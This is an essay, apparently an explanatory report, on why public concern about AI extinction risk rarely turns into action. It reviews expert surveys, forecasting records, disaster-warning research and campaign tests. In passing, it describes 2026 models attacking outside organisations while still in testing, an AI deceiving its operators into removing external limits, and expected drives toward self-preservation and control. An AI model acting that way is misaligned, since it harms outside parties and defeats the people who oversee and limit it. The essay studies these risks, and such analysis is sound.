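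Ordinary plans for the future are much weaker evidence that people disbelieve the warnings than they appear. Someone who puts the chance of extinction before they retire at 20% still has, by their own estimate, up to an 80% chance of needing a pension, so paying into one is sensible. Asking people about their own lifespan is more revealing. A 30-year-old who gives a 20% chance of human extinction within 20 years must, to be consistent, give at least a 20% chance of being dead by 50. If the same person puts the chance of dying by then at 3%, they have not applied the extinction estimate to their own life.

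## Is the public being reasonably sceptical?

Most people who do little about AI catastrophe have a defensible reason. They think it probably won't happen, and most AI researchers agree. Voters who call extinction likely but still rank AI low as an issue can't give that reason, though they may have others. People can doubt that a catastrophe is likely, that it is near, or that anything they do would affect it, and any one of these doubts can be sound when the others are not. For example, someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years may still be right that writing to a senator won't prevent it.

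### How likely do experts think it is?

The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. The typical researcher expected humanity to survive, while some thought it was in serious danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates, collected in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI improves slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it improves so fast that it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical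 tasks.

The institute also ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones. The two groups' forecasts about AI still differed widely at the end. Prominent people working on existential risk gave much higher figures in a February 2026 survey, although only 59 of them shared their answers.

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Median |
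|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, after rapid progress | 10% |
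| People prominent in existential-risk work, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100 | 25% |

The questions differ, but the highest figure is more than sixty times the lowest. A voter can find well-informed people who agree with any estimate in this range, but not with an estimate of zero. Even a 0.38% chance that all eight billion people die is an expected toll of about 30 million deaths.

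These numbers are all judgements, not measurements. Grace (2022) reports that in the 2022 round of the researchers' survey, the median chance given for extinction or something similar was 10% when the question specified a failure to control AI, but 5% when it asked about AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result shows how loosely people hold these figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey's wording inflates the danger, while the organiser replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. The format of the answer can also change the result enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute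 got a median of 5% when it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for the same chance as "1 in X".

Asking researchers what worries them avoids this problem. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) asked more than 4,000 of them for the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named an existential risk. The other 97% don't necessarily dismiss it, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about a harm that is already happening. Like voters, researchers seem to believe the risk is real but give other concerns priority. The survey also found that researchers and the public assess and rank the risks in similar ways, although O'Donovan and colleagues had expected them to differ markedly.

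Researchers may still want AI development to slow down. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Most of the public takes a similar position.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, about common objections to AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent, more like a new species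 than software, and expected it to develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

The 111 experts were fairly evenly split. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 35% that we can always turn AI systems off, and 51% that self-preservation and control drives will emerge. Yet 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts think both that the risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still warrant concern.

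Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of the experts were familiar with instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts who knew about methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

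If Field is right, some expert reassurance deserves less weight, because it comes from people who know how to build AI but have not studied how it might go wrong. But the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Experts who already worry are also more likely to read about safety, which could explain the correlation. When Field gave the experts a short passage to read, in some cases a vivid warning, their opinions barely changed. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

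### AI as a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most influential case for viewing AI as a tool. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a long chain of causes separates a more capable AI system from its effects on society. In their view, both benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system rather than when a company develops it. A hospital, for example, has to buy the system, a regulator may have to approve it, and staff have to decide what to let it do. Each step gives people a chance to limit harm.

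Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are outside the system. Rewriting its own code does not give an AI a bank account or permission to run a power station. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves too fast for society to respond.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's usage, a "normal" technology can still be harmful and unpredictable. They point out that delusions among chatbot users surprised most observers, while the expected wave of election manipulation by AI did not arrive. They conclude that institutions should concentrate on resilience, the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harms, including potentially catastrophic ones. They also admit that their framework may need revising once AI is far more advanced than today.

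The AI hacks of 2026 are a problem for this argument, because the models attacked outside organisations while their developers were still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that a system with a live internet connection has in effect been deployed, and that the organisations recovered. But the outside limits protect people only while someone maintains them, and competing companies or armies have reasons to remove them. A system able to deceive its operators might also persuade people to remove the limits.

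Someone who accepts the argument can reasonably be much less afraid of extinction, but they should still care about AI policy and want money spent on testing, cyber defence and emergency planning.

### Does rapid progress make catastrophe likely?

Sceptics often say that companies exaggerate what AI can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

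Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a great unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters did, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of the year, but the score had reached 94% by September.

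Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a group made up largely of junior AI professionals gave median predictions for 2025 that were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the group also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, so being very worried evidently did not prevent them from forecasting the near future well.

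All this undermines the belief that AI is too weak to be dangerous, but it does not show that catastrophe is likely. Progress on mathematics is evidence of what an AI system can do, but it is little evidence of whether the system would act against people's wishes or be in a position to do damage. Kestin and Soares's audience at Harvard and a sceptical engineer could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about what goals an AI system would pursue. Todd also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that changes in society lag behind changes in capability.

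The speed of AI progress does affect the odds, however. Optimists and pessimists on the institute's forecasting panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to step in before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Someone who trusts the panel's experts and has watched the events of 2026 should move from the experts' 2% towards their 10%. Even at 10%, five times higher, that person would still think a catastrophe probably won't happen.

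The low estimates that superforecasters gave in 2022 also deserve less weight now that AI progress has surprised them. They seem to have taken this into account. In 2026 they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among experts and a median of only 35% among the public.

### Is the danger too far off?

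In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that AI that outperforms humans was too far away to worry about. Past forecasts lend some support to their view. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. It also includes one from the same year by I. J. Good, one of the first people to raise concerns about AI, who thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before 2000. Money spent in 1965 on controlling such a machine would probably have been wasted, because nobody knew what kind of system it would be.

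This doubt was much stronger in 2016 than it is now. Some specialists no longer think the danger is distant. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The public expects slower progress than people who follow AI closely do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions, made in spring 2026, of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI could already manage three-hour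 tasks in April.

A distant danger may also need early action. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, and nobody has yet shown how to control systems much more capable than people. A voter who thinks dangerous AI is 15 years away can reasonably worry more about this month's rent, but would be wrong to conclude that governments can wait that long to act.

### Have false alarms made people stop listening?

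People may also discount a warning because earlier ones came to nothing, which disaster researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dennis Mileti thought this was largely a myth. He and Sorensen argued in their 1990 review that a false alarm does not make people respond less to the next warning if officials explain why the disaster did not happen.

Later studies challenged this view. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more where the local false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) was one standard deviation higher. The study measured casualties, so it could not show directly that the victims had ignored a warning.

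*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that can test that step. Volunteers decided, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using advice that gave false alarms at different rates. Very frequent false alarms made them follow the advice less and make worse decisions. A modest reduction in false alarms made little difference, and telling volunteers the probability of freezing helped more.

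Surveys have produced a different result again. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so people evidently tolerate many of them. The cry-wolf effect is probably real but limited, and it depends on how often false alarms occur and how well officials explain them.

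The AI catastrophe warnings of 2023 gave no date, so they have not failed yet. Those of September 2026 were more specific. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. If someone thought a 10% risk per decade and no risk at all were equally likely, ten safe years would lower the chance that the warning was right from 50% to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95), because a safe decade was 90% likely if the warning was right and certain if there was no danger. The three and a half years since the March 2023 letter are even weaker evidence, so survival so far is a poor reason to dismiss a warning of this kind.

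Some of the people who issue these warnings have made predictions that failed. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. In the same week as the September warnings, Bolt (2026) cited that mistake to argue against AI "doomerism" in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on a conservative news site. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, and Hinton's is one of the four that missed. Another is Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

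The ledger deliberately includes the most prominent predictions, so its record is worse than that of forecasters in general, who have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Its failed predictions are also about jobs and abilities, so they give good reason to doubt the timetables of people like Musk or Hinton, but weaker reason to doubt that a very capable system would be hard to control.

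There is little direct evidence on whether these mistakes have made the public trust the warners less. American concern about extinction fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, which could reflect a cry-wolf effect or fading news coverage. Concern later recovered. When new warnings came in September 2026, a resignation post by a researcher at Anthropic drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That much attention would be hard to explain if people had learned from earlier failures to ignore such warnings.

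### What is an hour of campaigning worth?

Someone who accepts that the danger is real and near can still doubt that their own effort matters. A voter might give AI catastrophe a 5% chance and believe that a good law would reduce it to 4%. If ten million hours of campaigning would raise the chance of passing the law by ten percentage points, one hour would raise it by one in 100 million. Because the law would remove one percentage point of risk, that hour would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion.

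We can compare this with her time by valuing a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules.

| Whose lives she counts | Value of one hour of campaigning |
|---|---|
| Only her own | A tenth of a cent |
| All 340 million Americans | $340,000 |
| All eight billion people | $8 million |

If she thinks only of herself, she should stay at home, because even an hour of overtime at the minimum wage is worth thousands of times more to her than campaigning. But if ten million people reason this way, the law loses the ten percentage points they could have added to its chance of passing, and the risk stays a tenth of a percentage point higher. Avoiding that extra risk would be worth $10,000 to each of them for one hour's work, and would prevent an expected eight million deaths worldwide. Each of them would gain if everyone campaigned, but would gain slightly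 more by letting the others do it. Economists call this a collective action problem. It means that each person can sensibly give the issue a low priority even when the combined result is disastrous for all of them.

People who care about others have a different reason not to spend the hour, which is that nobody knows whether ten million hours would have this effect. If the hour does 10,000 times less good than assumed, it is worth $34 to all Americans combined, about what many people earn in an hour. A badly written law could even increase the risk, for example by moving development to less careful companies. A generous voter could therefore reasonably give the hour to a cause with better evidence, such as vaccination.

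### Who does scepticism explain?

In The Argument's poll, 73% of people did not call extinction likely, and that doubt is enough to explain why they haven't acted. The share of doubters varies with the question asked. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, cited by SmarterArticles, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Many of those answers were probably not firm, but doubters may be closer to half of the public than to three-quarters.

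Some respected experts share these doubts. That does not prove that the doubters weighed the evidence, and the public's expectation that AI will develop slowly suggests that many have not kept up with it. Anyone who is confident that the chance of catastrophe is negligible also goes further than the experts do.

This explanation doesn't fit the quarter of voters who say extinction is likely but leave AI out of their top two issues, except for any who expect extinction only in the distant future. If people gave AI low priority mainly because they doubted extinction was likely, those who think it likely should rank AI much higher than those who don't. The Argument's figures show little sign of that, though rounding makes the comparison uncertain.

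Doubt about their own influence can explain why these voters don't campaign about AI, but it is a weaker explanation for why they rank AI below the cost of living in polls. One voter has no more power over inflation than over AI, and naming AI to a pollster takes no longer than naming the cost of living. For doubt about influence to explain the ranking, these voters would have to believe that politicians can do something about prices but nothing useful about AI.

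## Did the warnings give people anything to do?

The most prominent warnings about AI catastrophe gave ordinary readers nothing to do except, in some cases, sign them. The people behind them wanted AI companies to slow down or governments to intervene, and seldom explained how anyone else could help. Studies of frightening messages suggest that people respond more when a message also offers a way to reduce the danger. But nobody has properly tested this on AI warnings, and the AI campaigns that did make a clear demand have stayed small.

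### What a good warning contains

Mileti and Sorensen's 1990 review of disaster warnings lists what a warning should contain, and federal training for American emergency managers still follows that list. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), which supplies ready-made wording for 48 hazards, gives the five items: the hazard and its effects, what to do, which places and people are in danger, when to start and finish acting, and who is sending the warning. Mileti later added that a warning should explain how the action would reduce the harm.

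Mileti and Sorensen also recommended a mixed group of sources, such as a mayor together with scientists and the Red Cross, because residents differ in whom they trust. They wanted the wording to be clear, specific, accurate, certain and consistent. For example, "Get to high ground" isn't specific enough, because families have different ideas of what counts as high. It would be better to tell people to go higher than the top of City Hall.

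PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, contrasts two wildfire warnings. The weak one reads "Fire approaching. Evacuate now". The better one gives the neighbourhood in the fire's path, the highway to take south and the road that fire has already blocked. People who get the weak version need time to find out the rest before they leave. The National Academies report that people who already know about a hazard and how to protect themselves from it are more likely to act promptly.

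*Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, compared complete warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release with versions that each left out one item (the source, the hazard, the location, the time or the guidance on what to do). It measured, among other things, whether people understood and believed the warning, thought it applied to them, and expected the recommended action to work. The effects depended on both the missing item and the hazard. We therefore can't assume that leaving out guidance is always the worst omission, or use a wildfire experiment to determine which omission would most harm a warning about AI.

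Incomplete warnings are common. According to Sutton and colleagues, most emergency alerts that American officials send to mobile phones lack at least one of the five items.

The list also suits sudden emergencies better than slow ones. *The Warning Lexicon* describes the original federal guidelines for phone alerts, which required an event to be at least 50% likely and to need a response within the hour. By most experts' estimates, AI catastrophe meets neither condition. The confident tone that Mileti and Sorensen recommend is a particular problem, because it would hide real disagreement among experts about AI.

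### How five AI warnings compare with the list

The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023 had three prominent successors by the end of 2026.

The Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. More than 700 people had signed by then, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, reports that five Nobel laureates and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. The statement's context paragraph lists possible harms, from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction, and notes that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

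On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building advanced AI published "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They warned that AI research done by AI could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the tools were for slowing down if that ever became necessary. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

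Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work alongside their staff. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and a final part would govern how fast the most advanced models progress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, treats the essay as a request to the federal government. The essay came out five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that change to improve the chances of a law.

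The table shows scores for all five warnings. Because an AI catastrophe could reach everyone, the table uses "who must act" in place of "who is in danger". The scores are judgements, and a stricter or more lenient marker could change several of them by a grade.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Amodei's proposals, November 2026 |
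|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group of sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: rival companies, but only their staff | No: one company head |
| What will happen | Partly: questions about possible harms | Partly: extinction, but not how | Partly: a list of possible harms | Partly: AI outruns human control | Partly: misuse or loss of control |
| What to do | Yes: stop training stronger models for six months | Partly: make the risk a priority | Yes: prohibit superintelligence | Yes: develop ways to slow AI down | Yes: pass a law with five parts |
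| Who must act | Yes: AI laboratories, or else governments | No | No | Yes: the American government | Yes: legislators and AI companies |
| By when | Yes: immediately | No | Partly: companies aim to build it within a decade | No | Partly: now |
| How the action helps | Yes: time to write shared safety rules | No | Partly: nobody builds it until it is safe | Yes: an option to buy time | Yes: time and outside checks |
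| Could an ordinary reader do it? | No, only sign | No | No, only sign and share | No | No, only press legislators |

The bottom row is the most consistent. In every case, only companies or governments could carry out the remedy, and the most a reader could do was support it. The Future of Life Institute did ask for that support, inviting readers to sign and share the superintelligence statement. The institute's newsletter reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the count at over 50,000. Signing takes little effort, but many people did it when asked.

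Even people with some power asked others to act. In a July letter, employees of AI companies asked the government to act. In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to work together on pacing AI. The legislators had already passed laws, but a member of the public who read both letters would have learned mainly that each group was waiting for someone else to act.

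The pause letter has the best score, yet no company paused, so a complete warning is not enough. It may have failed because some of the people it addressed did not think a pause would work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded his proposals for a law, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He thinks the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

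### Agreement at the expense of detail

The five warnings also give conflicting advice. A reader who trusted all of them would be told that companies should stop for six months, that governments should ban superintelligence, that preparing ways to slow down is enough for now, and that a pause is, in Amodei's words, "both infeasible and undesirable". Disaster officials try to avoid conflicting advice because people who hear it tend to keep checking for more information instead of acting.

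A warning usually needs vaguer wording to attract a broad group of signers. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises "Pacing the Frontier" for handling this trade-off well. Its organisers left out the full extent of the danger and asked only for preparation, so people who disagreed about how bad things were and whether to slow down yet could all sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and it had 1,224 signers within about a day.

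Nate Soares, whose criticism thezvi reprints, thinks the organisers conceded too much. The letter opens by saying AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares points out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would announce that better commutes were not guaranteed. He also objects to the phrase "address emerging risks", because the public would take it to mean models that hack companies, while the signers could privately mean machines that wipe out humanity.

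thezvi accepts that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it as the price of getting so many signatures. Both of them have a point. By Mileti and Sorensen's standards, the letter gains on the range of its sources and loses on clarity. A flood warning rarely forces this choice, because one agency can look at the river gauge and issue the warning without negotiating the text with a thousand colleagues.

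### Does a remedy make fear more persuasive?

In psychology, a "fear appeal" is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a harm. In a model Kim Witte proposed in the 1990s, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them, and they ignore the message if the threat seems trivial or remote. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they stay afraid and try to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat, or deciding that someone is trying to manipulate them.

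If that is right, the lack of a remedy could explain why people don't name AI as a top issue in polls, as well as why they don't campaign. A voter who expects AI to end humanity and sees no way to prevent it might stop thinking about it, and then name the cost of living when a pollster asks about top issues. An observer might attribute this to normalcy bias, when the actual cause was that nobody had offered the voter anything useful to do.

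*A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the earlier experiments and found that stronger fear appeals had small positive correlations with people's attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15). Stronger claims that the recommended action would work had similar correlations (0.13 to 0.17). Behaviour changed most when a frightening message came with a convincing remedy, while a frightening message with a weak remedy produced the most defensiveness.

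*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered 127 papers and more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations relative to comparison groups. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people that they could do what it recommended or that doing so would help, and 0.21 when it told them neither.

These effects are modest. If we picked one person at random from those who had seen the frightening message and one from those who had seen the comparison message, the first would be more persuaded about 56% of the time with an effect of 0.21, and about 62% of the time with an effect of 0.43. If the frightening message made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

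Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for conditions in which fear appeals backfire and found none. That counts against the idea that an alarming message without a remedy makes people disengage. In their data, such messages still worked, though about half as well as messages with a remedy. However, they mostly compared different studies, and the studies that included a remedy may have differed in other ways too.

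Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, used a stricter test, including only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured what people did. A stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when people had good reason to think the remedy would work, and had no reliable effect when they did not. This result supports Witte's model, but very few experiments met these conditions, so it doesn't settle the disagreement with Tannenbaum and colleagues.

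Almost all of this research is about personal health and safety. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do, while the effect of writing to a senator about AI depends on thousands of others writing too, and then on Congress acting. A campaigner could honestly tell the smoker that quitting works, but could not promise the letter writer very much. The strongest honest claim would be about what the letter writers could achieve as a group, for instance that a bill has passed one chamber and needs three more votes in the other.

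### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the best-known test of what would get people to act on AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Forcing a choice keeps people from rating everything as important, which is a common problem.

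Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children, which scored most consistently. Messages about existential risk came last. They ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, and no better than fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The authors work for organisations with an interest in the result: two for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. An organisation that campaigns on everyday harms benefits from evidence that such campaigns work best. Still, the authors have no obvious wish to play down the risk of extinction, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

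The ranking is relative, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also greatly lower a theme's average. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so the thought of mass death cannot fully explain the existential risk theme's low score.

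The extinction messages may have failed because extinction is abstract, or because readers could not think of anything that would prevent it. The test does not show which, because Trippenbach and colleagues describe varying the theme and the rhetorical tactic, such as stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, but not what people could do about the problem. Respondents also only stated a preference, and nobody recorded whether they later signed or wrote anything. *The Warning Lexicon* cites research showing that people who face no real danger overestimate how likely they are to protect themselves.

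The focus groups suggest that even the winning theme, jobs, lacks a political remedy. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining is something people can do on their own, but it puts no pressure on anyone to regulate AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns on familiar harms will also reduce catastrophic risks. A parent who is angry about a chatbot's role in a teenager's suicide could demand safety tests before release, outside audits and legal liability. The same rules could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls. The federal plans to override state AI laws give reason to doubt that the campaigns will reduce catastrophic risks, because the plans protect child safety rules more than rules on catastrophic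 risk.

### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze showed that talk of annihilation can move the public. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Doctors campaigning for the freeze toured the United States and told audiences what one nuclear bomb would do to their city.

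The campaign also gave people something to do locally. Supporters could put the freeze to a vote at a town meeting, collect signatures to get it on a ballot, or persuade a city council to endorse it. Well over a hundred Vermont towns backed it in March 1982. That autumn, ten states held referendums on it, and voters in nine approved it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding version in May 1983.

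The two governments never adopted the freeze, and historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to later arms treaties. But the campaign mobilised far more people than AI campaigners have.

Trippenbach and colleagues reply to the example of *The Day After* by saying that people in 1983 remembered real bombing. They do not discuss the freeze, but the same reply would apply to it.

This reply explains part of the difference, since nobody can show photographs of a city that AI destroyed. The reply fits the American campaign less well, because bombers had not destroyed cities on the American mainland and many of the marchers were born after the war. Memories of the war also can't explain the timing. They were fresher in 1970 than in 1982, but the mass campaign came later, after arms talks had stalled, a new president had spoken of winning the arms race and Forsberg had supplied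 the demand.

A simple demand and a date on which to act were not enough to draw a crowd to the October 2026 walkout to freeze AI. Its slogan was as simple as Forsberg's, but turnout in San Francisco was tiny. The comparison is harsh on a new campaign, since Forsberg's had two years of local organising behind it before its largest march. A walkout may also look less useful than a town vote, because it produces no decision.

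### How far has anyone tested the explanation?

The best-known warnings asked the public for little or nothing, which plausibly reduced the response. Studies of fear appeals support this explanation, as does the survey of household preparations by Wood and colleagues. So does the success of people who oppose local data centres, who know where to go and who will decide. The response of governments partly fits too. The one-sentence extinction statement helped to produce summits and declarations, while binding duties in California came from people who had drafted a bill.

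None of this shows that people who fear AI would do more if they had a better option. PauseAI has offered marches and letter-writing since 2023 and remains small. That could mean the explanation is wrong, or that most people have never heard of PauseAI or think marching is useless. It is impossible to tell without asking people what they know about PauseAI and whether they think marching would help.

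An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would recruit people who say AI is likely to cause human extinction and randomly assign each person to read one of three warnings. All three would describe the danger in the same words. The first would include nothing else. The second would add that readers can write to their representative in support of a particular bill. The third would also explain how the bill would reduce the danger, how close it is to passing and when similar letters have changed a vote.

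Everyone would then see the same page, with a button that sends the letter. If only some groups had the button, the others would send fewer letters simply because they had no way to send one. The researchers would count the letters sent and ask people whether they thought a letter would help. A month later, without mentioning the study, they would ask each person which two issues mattered most to them.

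The experiment would need to be large, because few people write to politicians. If 2% of one group sent the letter and 4% of another did, each group would need about 1,140 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since 27% of American voters call extinction likely, the researchers would have to screen roughly 12,700 voters to find enough for three groups. Three more groups could read about job losses, with the same three endings. If extinction messages did as well as job messages when both came with a convincing remedy, the missing remedy would explain more of extinction's poor result in the 2025 test than the theme would.

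The strongest evidence against the explanation would be if people in the third group agreed that the letter would help but still didn't send it. If they sent many more letters but ranked AI no higher a month later, the lack of a remedy would explain why believers do so little, but not why they rank AI below the cost of living.

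## Does the conduct of those giving the warning undercut it?

AI companies give people a reason to doubt warnings of catastrophe by continuing to build what their leaders say could kill everyone. But many people who gave the warnings do not build AI, and distrust of the companies can make people want more regulation. There is more direct evidence that the companies' conduct has put off politicians than that it has reassured voters.

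### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people respond to a possible emergency when others are present. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% left to report the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two people whom the researchers had planted to ignore it. When three real participants shared the room, somebody reported the smoke in 38% of the groups, as Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Bystander Apathy*.

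If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting and ignored one another, at least one would have reported about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). But the samples were small. The 38% is three groups out of eight, and the 10% is one student out of ten.

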